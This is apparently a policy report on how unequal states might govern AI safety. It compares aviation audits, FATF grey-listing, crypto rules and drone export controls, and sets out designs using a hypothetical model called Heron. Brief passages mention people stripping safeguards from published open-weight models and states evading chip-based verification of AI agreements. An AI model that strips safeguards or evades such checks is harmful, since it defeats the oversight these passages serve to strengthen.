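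Capacity-building and safety compete for money and time at a summit, but a country cannot do much about safety without trained staff. The Call for Control seems to recognize this, as it says oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits and asks for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya, South Africa and Moldova signed it, so at least in these cases the fear of exclusion influenced the text more than it discouraged countries from signing. The fear may have mattered more in India, which did not sign, but its government also wants to build its own models, which may have been another reason.

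China has made access the centre of its own AI diplomacy. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Its declared aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. President Xi Jinping warned of "new historical injustices" in AI, DW reported. He promised that over five years China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

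The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that few African countries had joined and described the signing as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. The claim about African countries looks wrong, because MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders, about a third of the total. The criticism of the commitments is more convincing, because the announced aims contain no testing duty, reporting format or limit. This also makes it hard to place WAICO on any of the four levels yet.

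Joining WAICO does not show that a country wants weak rules. Indonesia and Brazil, which took action against Grok and World, are both founders. They may want Chinese training and technology as well as the power to restrict a product that harms their citizens.

Kazakhstan shows that a country can join several of these groupings at once. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and in September its president signed the Call for Control. The American-led summit in June also produced a statement in favour of AI growth, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Belonging to every group is a sensible precaution for a country that imports its AI,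 but it makes the country's signature weak evidence of what it would do if the groups disagreed.

The General Assembly gave the UN's scientific panel three years but scheduled only one more meeting of the UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Countries without their own experts therefore get a shared account of the risks from the UN but must still work out for themselves which rules would reduce those risks.

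### The network of AI safety institutes

Joint testing has advanced furthest in a small group of government institutes. At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed that their institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor AI harms and safety incidents, according to the UK government. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

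The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names in 2025. The new name describes the members' joint work, which is mainly comparing methods of measurement. It may also make membership easier for a US administration that dislikes international safety rules. Officials can continue the network's technical exercises on chatbots and AI agents while their leaders disagree.

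The founding group did not include China, India, Brazil or the UAE, so it lacked both the country with the largest share of AI users and the country with the most internet users. Kenya was the only African member, and its membership shows that a country can join without running the models itself. Uneven adoption affected what each member did more than which countries joined.

The Paris Call's signatories want the network to make evaluation results more comparable and more accessible to other regions. This could help states that cannot judge a test report. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model before release. Its members need agreements that companies can refuse, and countries outside the network depend on what members choose to publish.

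### The United States, China and the states that host developers

The American government now openly rejects the kind of institution that the Call for Control proposes. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. Støre told Zeff and colleagues he had the impression that for Trump "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition."

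American domestic policy also weighs against an international agreement. Under an executive order Trump signed in June, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, so signing a call for mandatory testing three months later would have contradicted it. The government's AI testing centre also has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An American official might reasonably ask what the country would gain from an international body when it can already examine most of the leading models and other governments would learn more.

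But hosting developers cannot be the whole explanation. The United States was also home to the leading companies in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden's administration endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. Within weeks of President Trump's return to office, the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris. Neither its role as host nor its adoption rate could have changed much in that time, so the change of government is the most likely cause. Models have since become far more capable, which may have raised the stakes for any president, but most of that progress came after the refusal.

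China's position is harder to read. It joined the Bletchley declaration and the 2025 Paris statement, but not the Seoul ministers' statement or the Call for Control. It is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In the UN, every country has a vote and China has a veto in the Security Council, whereas Western governments write most of the texts from their own summits. If China prefers the UN, the reason is probably a mix of a sincere wish for inclusion and a wish to avoid detailed commitments.

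Smaller countries that host AI developers have behaved differently. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, signed the Paris Call, as did both companies. The UK, where Google DeepMind is based, also signed. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when the UK takes over the G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported in September. Three days after the Paris meeting, the UK and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security and international governance, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These governments have companies to protect but little hope of dominating AI on their own, so common rules could give them more influence over American and Chinese developers.

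Developers have asked for some coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council on 23 September that countries needed common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Their request weakens the claim that governments stay out of agreements because their companies insist on it. It does not prove that companies would accept binding limits, since they may prefer a single mild standard to many strict national ones.

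The United States and China have negotiated on AI directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no means of verification, but it concerned a danger that both governments understood and neither could gain from.

In July, experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems. They suggested responding to incidents involving open-weight models and reporting systemic risks in finance. A faulty model in a payment system could hurt both American and Chinese banks, and either government could warn the other without revealing how its best models work.

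## How have other global safety standards coped with uneven national rules?

Global safety standards have coped best where governments that neglect them lose something they need. A country with weak aviation oversight can lose flights to the United States and Europe, and one with weak controls on money laundering can lose foreign investment. The agreement on exporting large drones carried no such penalty, and the United States limited its exports for years while China and then Turkey supplied most of the new buyers.

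### Auditing the regulator in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and accident investigations. A state that cannot follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO audits the national regulators that are supposed to inspect airlines, but does not inspect airlines itself.

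ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions on eight building blocks of oversight, which include having an aviation law, employing qualified staff, licensing airlines, inspecting them regularly and making sure they fix problems. A state's score is the share of relevant questions it satisfies, so 420 out of 600 is 70%. A state can prove remotely that it has passed a missing law, but for many other questions ICAO sends a team to check in person.

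States scored an average of 68.67% in audits from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. They did worst on resolving safety problems (57%), continuing to inspect companies after licensing them (63%) and having qualified staff (63%). All three depend more on enforcement capacity than on the text of a law. Aviacionaldia reported that the average reached 69.8% in 2025, with the same three weaknesses.

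ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines, and governments can delay its audits. Between 2022 and 2024, it postponed ten activities at the request of the states concerned. Penalties come instead from the United States and the EU, which control access to two of the largest air travel markets.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign regulators oversee their airlines to ICAO standards. It has two ratings, and a country gets the lower one, Category 2, if, for example, it lacks the necessary laws, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. When the FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019, the country's airlines could no longer start new flights to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). The rating applied to every Costa Rican airline, however safe it was, so any that wanted to add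 US flights had a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

The EU's Air Safety List, first published in 2006, goes further and bans airlines from European airspace. It can cover every airline in a country whose regulator does not oversee them properly. After the June 2026 update, the list named 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

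That update removed Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines had been on the list from the beginning. ch-aviation (2026) reported that the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended the certificates of five airlines shortly before, leaving seven. The ban seems to have influenced the regulator, but this took twenty years, during which the ban kept Kyrgyz airlines out of Europe without making domestic flights in Kyrgyzstan any safer.

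The EU also lists airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports that only 8% of Europeans say they would still book with a listed airline, but just half have heard of the list, and people may act differently when a ticket is cheap. The Commission also says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. That is plausible, but the Commission runs the list and is hardly a neutral judge.

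The threat of a ban is more useful when it comes with technical help. A ban gives a finance ministry a reason to pay for inspectors, but they still need training. The FAA and the EU's aviation safety agency both train and advise foreign regulators, and ICAO uses its audits to show states and donors what needs fixing. Training may achieve little if the ministry then does not pay for the inspectors' salaries or vehicles.

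A state can improve quickly when it has a specific list of faults, as Nigeria did. It scored 70.12% in a 2023 audit (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). Its regulator drew up a plan to correct the problems, and the score rose to 91.45% after an ICAO team returned in April 2026 to check (Izuora, *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance*, 2026).

These scores measure oversight, not safety itself. Flying has become much safer since the audits began in 1999, but aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training also improved. Poorer states get some of that safety from the aircraft they import. Boeing and Airbus make most large passenger jets, and American and European regulators certify each design before an airline can use it, so a country with few inspectors doesn't have to establish for itself that the design is safe.

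### The FATF's grey list

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards now also cover the financing of terrorism, and more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow them. The standards require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and require governments to investigate and prosecute.

Experts from other countries grade a country's laws and, separately, whether its system works, for example whether prosecutors win cases. The FATF calls this a mutual evaluation. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to improve. If it does not do enough, the FATF puts it on a public list of places under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, and agrees on an action plan with its government. Before the FATF takes a country off the list, inspectors visit to check that the reforms are real.

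The FATF has a separate blacklist for countries that do not cooperate, such as North Korea, and asks other governments to take measures against them, but not against countries on the grey list. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (FATF, 2024) says that the FATF's standards do not envisage banks cutting off entire classes of customers. Banks and investors often become more cautious about grey-listed countries anyway, because they expect extra checks and trouble with their own regulators.

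*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The paper covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It uses a machine learning technique to choose, from many possible influences such as interest rates and credit ratings, the ones that best explain capital flows, and allows for these in its estimate.

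The 7.6% is a share of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, it means $1.9 billion less foreign money coming in per quarter. The fall seems to be sharpest at the time of the listing. In a simpler analysis of the quarters before and after, inflows dropped and then largely recovered.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller effect of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same country. We would expect a smaller number because they wanted to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. They also found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. Foreign banks that have closed their accounts with a country's banks have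 to spend money to reopen them.

Earlier research was mixed. One study of 38 tax havens found little effect, while another found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer international payments. The most recent evidence points to a moderate cost. None of this shows that the grey list reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured the response of the formal financial system, and laundering is hard to measure because launderers don't report their income.

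### How the UAE got off the list

The UAE, which now has the world's highest AI adoption, grew as a financial centre partly by making it easy to set up a company. FATF's *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2020) counted 39 company registries, which had helped free zones grow but also made companies easier to misuse. The evaluators thought most of the necessary laws were in place, but were more concerned that there had been few prosecutions for money laundering, particularly in Dubai.

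The UAE joined the FATF's grey list on 4 March 2022 and left it on 23 February 2024, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2024). Investment International reported that, while listed, the country created an office to coordinate its work against money laundering and a special court for financial crime. The FATF also credited it with more investigations and prosecutions, more staff and money for its financial intelligence unit, more requests to foreign governments for evidence, and penalties for companies that broke the rules.

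There is little sign that the listing had deterred investors. Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose from $22.7 billion in 2022 to $30.7 billion in 2023, according to UN figures published by the UAE government. Investment might have risen even more without the listing, and one country's experience doesn't disprove an average effect. Still, the government acted without waiting for investment to fall, perhaps because the listing threatened the country's reputation as a financial centre.

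Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, welcomed the reforms but said it was too early to judge them and that political will had "been historically lacking", fDi Intelligence reported. A government that reforms to get off a list may lose interest once it is off. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results, so it should show whether the UAE's prosecutors have kept up their work.

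The UAE remained a business hub after tightening its rules. This is the best precedent here for a fast-adopting state with light regulation, and it suggests that such a state will accept stricter rules when its foreign partners care about them. But the UAE's partners were the world's largest banks, and it could hardly do business without them.

### The cost to states that did not write the rules

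The FATF's founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission, Australia and seven smaller European countries. None was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. In February 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the FATF's grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa.

Critics object that rules written by rich states burden poorer ones. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite research linking grey-listing to less development aid, and an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that grey-listing can trap developing countries in a cycle of superficial compliance.

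A small economy may suffer more from the listing because its banks bring in less revenue to cover the cost of extra checks. Suppose a large American bank earns $50,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small African country. If the listing means $80,000 of extra checks, the American bank will probably close the account. If it earns $5 million from a bank in Dubai, it can spend $500,000 on checks and still want the business. The small country loses its access to dollars even if its banks are no worse than Dubai's.

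Poorer states also find it harder to get off the list. Uganda needed four years, twice as long as the UAE. Burkina Faso missed its last deadline in December 2022 and was still on the list more than a year later. Its remaining tasks included giving its supervisors more resources, which the country was short of. The continued listing of Syria and Yemen is harder to justify. The FATF decided in 2014 that both had completed their action plans, but it could not send inspectors because of the security situation, and both were still listed ten years later.

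The objection does not show that poorer countries would be better off without the standard. Corrupt officials who hide stolen public money abroad greatly harm the people they steal from. The FATF also lists richer countries. Croatia and Türkiye were on the list in early 2024, and Ukraine's Ministry of Finance's *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 11-13 лютого 2026 року* (2026) reports that Kuwait joined it in February 2026, along with Papua New Guinea. Singapore and Mexico have recently held the FATF's presidency, so the G7 countries no longer run it alone.

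The objection is strongest on the penalty. The FATF designed it as a warning, and private companies decide how much it costs a country. The FATF can ask banks not to abandon whole countries, but it cannot stop them.

### Crypto transfers

The FATF extended its standards to crypto companies in 2018. One of them, the "travel rule", requires a company sending crypto to collect information about the sender and the recipient and pass it to the receiving company, much as banks do.

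Of the 109 countries that answered the FATF's (2026) question on the travel rule, 91 (83%) had passed a law to implement it, up from 73% the year before. But 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it. The FATF's network has 205 members, so only about 44% are known to have a law and 18% to have acted on it. Some of the others have banned crypto companies and have less need of the rule.

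These answers are also unverified. The FATF's own assessments are less favorable. Only 52 of the 149 countries assessed by April 2026 were fully or largely compliant with its crypto standard, and countries with little capacity had the most trouble.

A gap in one country affects others because a company can't send the information if the company at the other end isn't ready to receive it. Crypto companies can also register in a country with weak supervision and serve customers elsewhere, and only a little over a third of the countries with licensing rules apply them to companies registered abroad. FATF (2026) describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 for fraudsters and North Korean hackers. After the issuer of a digital currency froze more than $29 million linked to the group, it launched its own currency and advertised that nobody could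 freeze it.

Some crypto activity has no company to supervise. People can send coins directly between wallets they control themselves, and some trading runs on software that nobody clearly controls. The FATF's standards do not apply to truly decentralised trading systems. Only four countries require any decentralised service to have a licence, and only two have licensed one.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement between 35 countries, dates from 1987 and aims to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of the most sensitive systems. These are missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The regime has no inspectors, and each government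 judges its own exports. China and Israel, both important drone exporters, are not members (Fortune, 2016).

Large American drones such as the Reaper were over the threshold, and the United States refused most requests for them. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) found that only three countries had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to only one country in that period.

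China had several reasons to sell military drones. The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) cites a forecast that countries other than the United States and its close allies would spend $56 billion on them during the decade. Sales also gave China contacts with foreign armed forces, including some that could not buy from anyone else. The Western Journal reported that RUSI, a British defence research institute, called China "a no-questions-asked exporter of drones" and noted that its prices were far lower.

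Turkey then overtook China to become the world's largest supplier by 2021, and all six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 chose its Bayraktar TB2, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank. Buyers could use the drones almost immediately. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) reports that Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in a war that autumn, perhaps with Turkish contractors operating them.

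The American government loosened its drone export policy in steps. In 2020 it began treating some drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive, which removed the presumption that their export would be denied. President Biden kept that policy, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, and in January 2025 his outgoing administration allowed more flexibility for partners with strong export controls of their own. In September 2025 the Trump administration began to review drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones.

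On the American side, this looks like a race to the bottom. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department said the 2025 change would "advance U.S. competitiveness abroad". The United States made the change without waiting for the other members to agree.

But America's rivals had not loosened any rules. China had never joined the regime. Turkey is a member, but the TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the threshold, so Turkey could sell it without breaking its commitments. The United States loosened its own rules in 2020 but did not win back the market, since all six new buyers in 2022 chose Turkey. They probably cared more about price, delivery times and the TB2's record in recent wars than about American export policy.

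The threshold was based on range and payload, which are sensible measures for a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead but a poor guide to how dangerous a drone is. It put the Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, in the most restricted category but left out the TB2, which has destroyed tanks in several wars. Technology and outside suppliers had therefore made the standard ineffective for armed drones before the United States abandoned it. Competition explains why the United States did so better than it explains why armed drones spread.

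The United States tried to replace the standard in 2016, when the Obama administration proposed international rules for drone exports. Fifty-three countries agreed to start discussions. China stayed out, and the talks produced nothing, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Some American analysts now see exports as a benefit. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying more missiles and drones to chosen partners is part of the solution to today's threats. American sellers can attach conditions on use and training, which helps if the buyer would otherwise go to a less careful supplier, but only if the conditions are strict. The Washington Institute (2025), which supported the change, noted that the government had not yet set out clear principles on which drones it would sell to whom.

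### What held the regimes together

| | Aviation | Money laundering | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the standard asks | Laws, staff, licensing and inspections that meet ICAO standards | Customer checks, reports of suspicious payments, prosecutions | Presumption against exporting the largest systems |
| Who checks | ICAO auditors, the FAA, EU experts | Experts from other countries | Each exporting government |
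| What happens to a state that falls short | Its airlines may lose access to American or European routes | Public listing, and more cautious banks and investors | Nothing automatic |
| Measured result | Average audit score of about 70% | Inflows fall after listing; no measure of laundering; most travel-rule laws not yet enforced | 18 new countries with armed drones, 2011–2019 |

In aviation and finance, a few actors can refuse access. An international flight has to land somewhere, and most international payments pass through a few large banks. ICAO and the FATF have little power of their own, but they give American officials, European officials and private banks a common basis for deciding whom to refuse. Refusing access doesn't require every country's consent, so the EU could ban Kyrgyz airlines whether or not Kyrgyzstan's neighbours agreed.

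The checks also go beyond laws. The UAE had most of the right laws when evaluators criticised its lack of prosecutions, and Nigeria had to show an ICAO team evidence of its corrections. In each case, officials knew what they had to do to improve the result. Syria and Yemen had no way to improve theirs, so the penalties served only as punishment.

The FATF's records on banks and crypto make the most useful comparison, because the organisation, evaluation method and list are the same for both. Banks have followed customer-check rules for decades, and their regulators can close them. The FATF has less influence over crypto, especially where people can trade without a company. This is partly because the crypto rules date only from 2018. But more time will not bring in trading systems that nobody controls, because the standard excludes them by design.

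The drone regime had no inspectors or penalty, and China was not a member, so its failure can't be blamed on any one of these alone. Even a well-inspected agreement would have struggled while a non-member was offering cheaper drones to buyers who had been refused.

### Why AI is harder

A regulator can keep an AI company out of the hospitals it oversees, much as the FAA can keep an airline from starting new routes. But software is easy to copy, and an open-weight model on someone's laptop is harder to control, like crypto in a private wallet. The FATF reports that criminals could use open-weight models to get around the safeguards of commercial services.

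AI models are also harder to inspect than aircraft. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of accident investigations which lapses lead to crashes, while AI evaluators have far less evidence about which test results predict harm. In the joint tests by government institutes, results varied with the language and the judge. An aircraft that passes its tests also stays much the same until someone modifies it, whereas a developer can change a hosted model overnight. ICAO avoids part of the problem by examining national regulators rather than aircraft, but many countries have no AI regulator to examine, and no authority has first certified the models, as American and European officials do for jets.

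The strongest AI suppliers are divided too. The United States and Europe wanted broadly the same rules for aviation and banking, and they controlled the main markets. But the American government has rejected international governance of AI, and China has not signed the Call for Control, so the situation looks more like that of drones. A country that refuses an American model on safety grounds may be able to get a Chinese one instead, or the reverse.

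The comparison with drones fits only some AI systems. A government that buys an armed drone usually expects to use it against others, so it has little reason to ask the seller for restrictions. The same is true of AI tools for cyberattacks. But a government that buys a medical chatbot for its own clinics wants it to be safe, and can gain from a strict standard even if its neighbours don't adopt one.

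## Which designs for AI safety standards could work among unequal states?

No single design would protect every country, because some risks come from how developers build a model and others from how people use it. Safety duties for the few frontier developers would do the most to address dangerous capabilities, while incident reporting and local testing would do more to address everyday failures. Open-weight models are hard to govern under all five designs described here.

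### One model in three countries

A hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. A company in Corvia, which has a national testing institute, builds a frontier model called Heron. Dorland's regulator blocks Heron because the company refuses to show officials its safety tests. Esmar has no testing body, and within a year 60% of its adults use Heron, including many nurses and doctors.

Heron has four problems. It can help a skilled attacker break into a power grid's controls. In Esmari, the language of Esmar, it sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A gang in Esmar uses it to imitate the voices of people in Dorland and ask their parents for money. Six months after the launch, the company publishes Heron's weights, and somebody removes the safeguards and shares the altered copy.

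### A floor for frontier developers

Under this design, only the states that host frontier developers take on binding duties, and every country keeps its own rules on how hospitals, banks and police forces use AI. It could work in four steps:

1. The host states agree on a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶ operations.
2. A developer above the threshold tells its national regulator before training begins.
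3. Independent evaluators test the model for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. The developer reduces any serious risk before it releases the model.

Very few governments would have to agree to a standard that covered only developers above California's threshold. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, estimate that even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it, so the United States and China might be the only countries that host such developers.

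A minimum standard would also duplicate little of what other governments already do. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Bans covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait until someone misuses it.

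Corvia's evaluators would probably discover that Heron can attack power grids, and people in Dorland and Esmar would be safer even though neither country had signed anything. But they would be unlikely to check the drug doses Heron gives in Esmari.

The main objection is that the two necessary signatories are among the least willing, and neither signed the Call for Control. Supporters can reply that a floor would require much less than a general treaty. Both governments would suffer if a criminal group learned to shut down power grids, and each could write the same tests into its own law without letting foreign inspectors in. But they have had this reason to agree for several years and have not done so.

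The threshold would also become outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold, so its developer would have no duty to test it.

A minimum safety standard for open-weight models has to take effect before release, since users can change a model afterwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists making models resistant to harmful modification among the field's unsolved problems. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will probably remove them.

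### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models, borrowing from the international regimes for aviation and money laundering. The organisation would set minimum standards for national regulators and check whether each country met them. Members would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling AI chips to such countries.

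These bans are market-access conditions, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write them into its own law to get its certificate. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement. Under this design, the bans would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But if a large market left, other members might leave too.

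Whether a country joined would depend on who was already a member. Suppose Esmar's companies earn $300 million a year selling AI-based software to member countries, and an adequate regulator would cost $40 million. Joining would then be worthwhile. If the members were a few small states that bought only $10 million worth, Esmar would do better to stay out. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major states could start the organisation and draw in the rest.

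Esmar could also ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, though Esmar would still have to punish the ones that broke the rules. Outside monitoring is the proposal's best feature for a country without a testing body, since building one takes years.

If Corvia refused to join, members would turn away products that contained Heron, including software that Esmar's companies had built on it. Esmar would then have a strong reason to drop Heron or pressure Corvia. But customs officers cannot tell whether a programmer used Heron when writing software, so members would depend heavily on exporters' honesty.

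Under the standards Trager and colleagues sketch, Corvia's regulator would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres if Corvia joined. That might deal with the power grid problem. But Esmar has no frontier developer, so it could meet these standards without anyone checking the information its nurses get from Heron. The organisation would need separate standards for AI in health care to prevent the wrong doses.

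The hardest objection to international inspection is that inspectors who learned how a leading company trains its models could pass the knowledge on, and rival governments would try to place their own people among them. Trager and colleagues reply that each state's regulator would inspect its own companies, while the international organisation would inspect only the regulator. A state could also propose a standard based on secret knowledge without explaining the reason for it, much as governments give intelligence to nuclear inspectors without naming their sources. They concede that states would still withhold some useful information.

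This reply creates another difficulty, because Dorland would have to trust what Corvia's officials told the organisation. Later research looks for ways to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record, for example, how much power a data centre uses
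- programmes that protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could begin the last three with fairly little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, devices and sensors until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade checks, which is a good reason to combine several methods.

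All six concern thousands of chips running for months. They could help Dorland confirm that Corvia had declared Heron's training, but they would not help it find an altered copy on a laptop. An import ban would not stop that copy either, because it need not pass through a port.

### Relying on another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, Dorland and Esmar would accept the results of Corvia's testing institute as if they had done the testing themselves. The three governments would first agree on methods and a report format, and check that each other's institutes were competent and independent. Each report would name the exact version of the model tested. After a major update, recognition would lapse until the institute retested the model.

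This could save a lot of time. If twenty countries each took three weeks to test Heron, one after another, the company would wait more than a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that developers will not want to arrange access differently for each institute or go through repeated tests that yield the same evidence. It suggests that institutes could specialise, with one focusing on biological risks, for example, and another on how models work internally.

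If many countries rely on one institute's tests, they all share its mistakes. Suppose Corvia's institute has a 20% chance of missing Heron's ability to attack power grids. That chance stays at 20% however many countries rely on the institute. If a second, equally skilled institute tested the model independently, the chance that both would miss the ability would fall to 4%. Governments could require tests from two institutes for the worst dangers, which would take six weeks of testing instead of the sixty needed if twenty countries each ran their own. The real reduction in risk would be smaller than the drop from 20% to 4%, because institutes that use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

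Esmar would face a further problem, because a model's good result in English is weak evidence that it will give correct doses in Esmari. Esmar should therefore recognise only some of Corvia's results. It could accept Corvia's finding on whether a model can plan a cyberattack, since that depends little on the country, but it should insist on local tests for medical advice.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Otherwise a country like Esmar might supply translators for years and still be unable to run a test itself.

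A report also protects people only if an official can act on it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on their findings. Dorland can act on an unfavorable report because its regulator can block a product. Esmar would need a similar power, which it could give its health ministry by law much sooner than it could train evaluators.

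The arrangement also depends on the main host taking part. According to Adan and colleagues, the United States joined the institutes' first two joint tests but not the third. For open weights, Corvia's report would describe the version the company published and would not be reliable evidence about the altered copy.

### Reporting incidents across borders

A reporting agreement would require companies and public bodies to tell a national office when AI causes serious harm. If the incident met a threshold shared by all members, the office would have to warn every state where people used the same model. A small international secretariat could look for incidents with a common cause.

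Much depends on the threshold for what counts as an incident. Suppose Heron's advice seriously injures 60 patients in three months, each in a different clinic in Esmar. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to one person's health, so all 60 cases would count. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so none of the 60 would count. The OECD's framework also covers cases in which AI nearly caused harm, so a nurse who spotted a wrong dose in time could report it.

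*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Under these, some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, require an immediate response even if nobody has been harmed yet. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report smallpox. The criteria also include whether harm is spreading across borders or is irreversible, and they group incidents that share a cause.

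Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two a warning and three neither. Grok's sexualised images warranted a response only when the team assessed them together, because a single image did not seem severe enough. The exercise shows that officials could use the criteria, but it is weak evidence of how many future incidents the criteria would catch, because the team chose both the criteria and the incidents. One of the three incidents that warranted neither a response nor a warning was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and some governments would surely want to know about such a plot.

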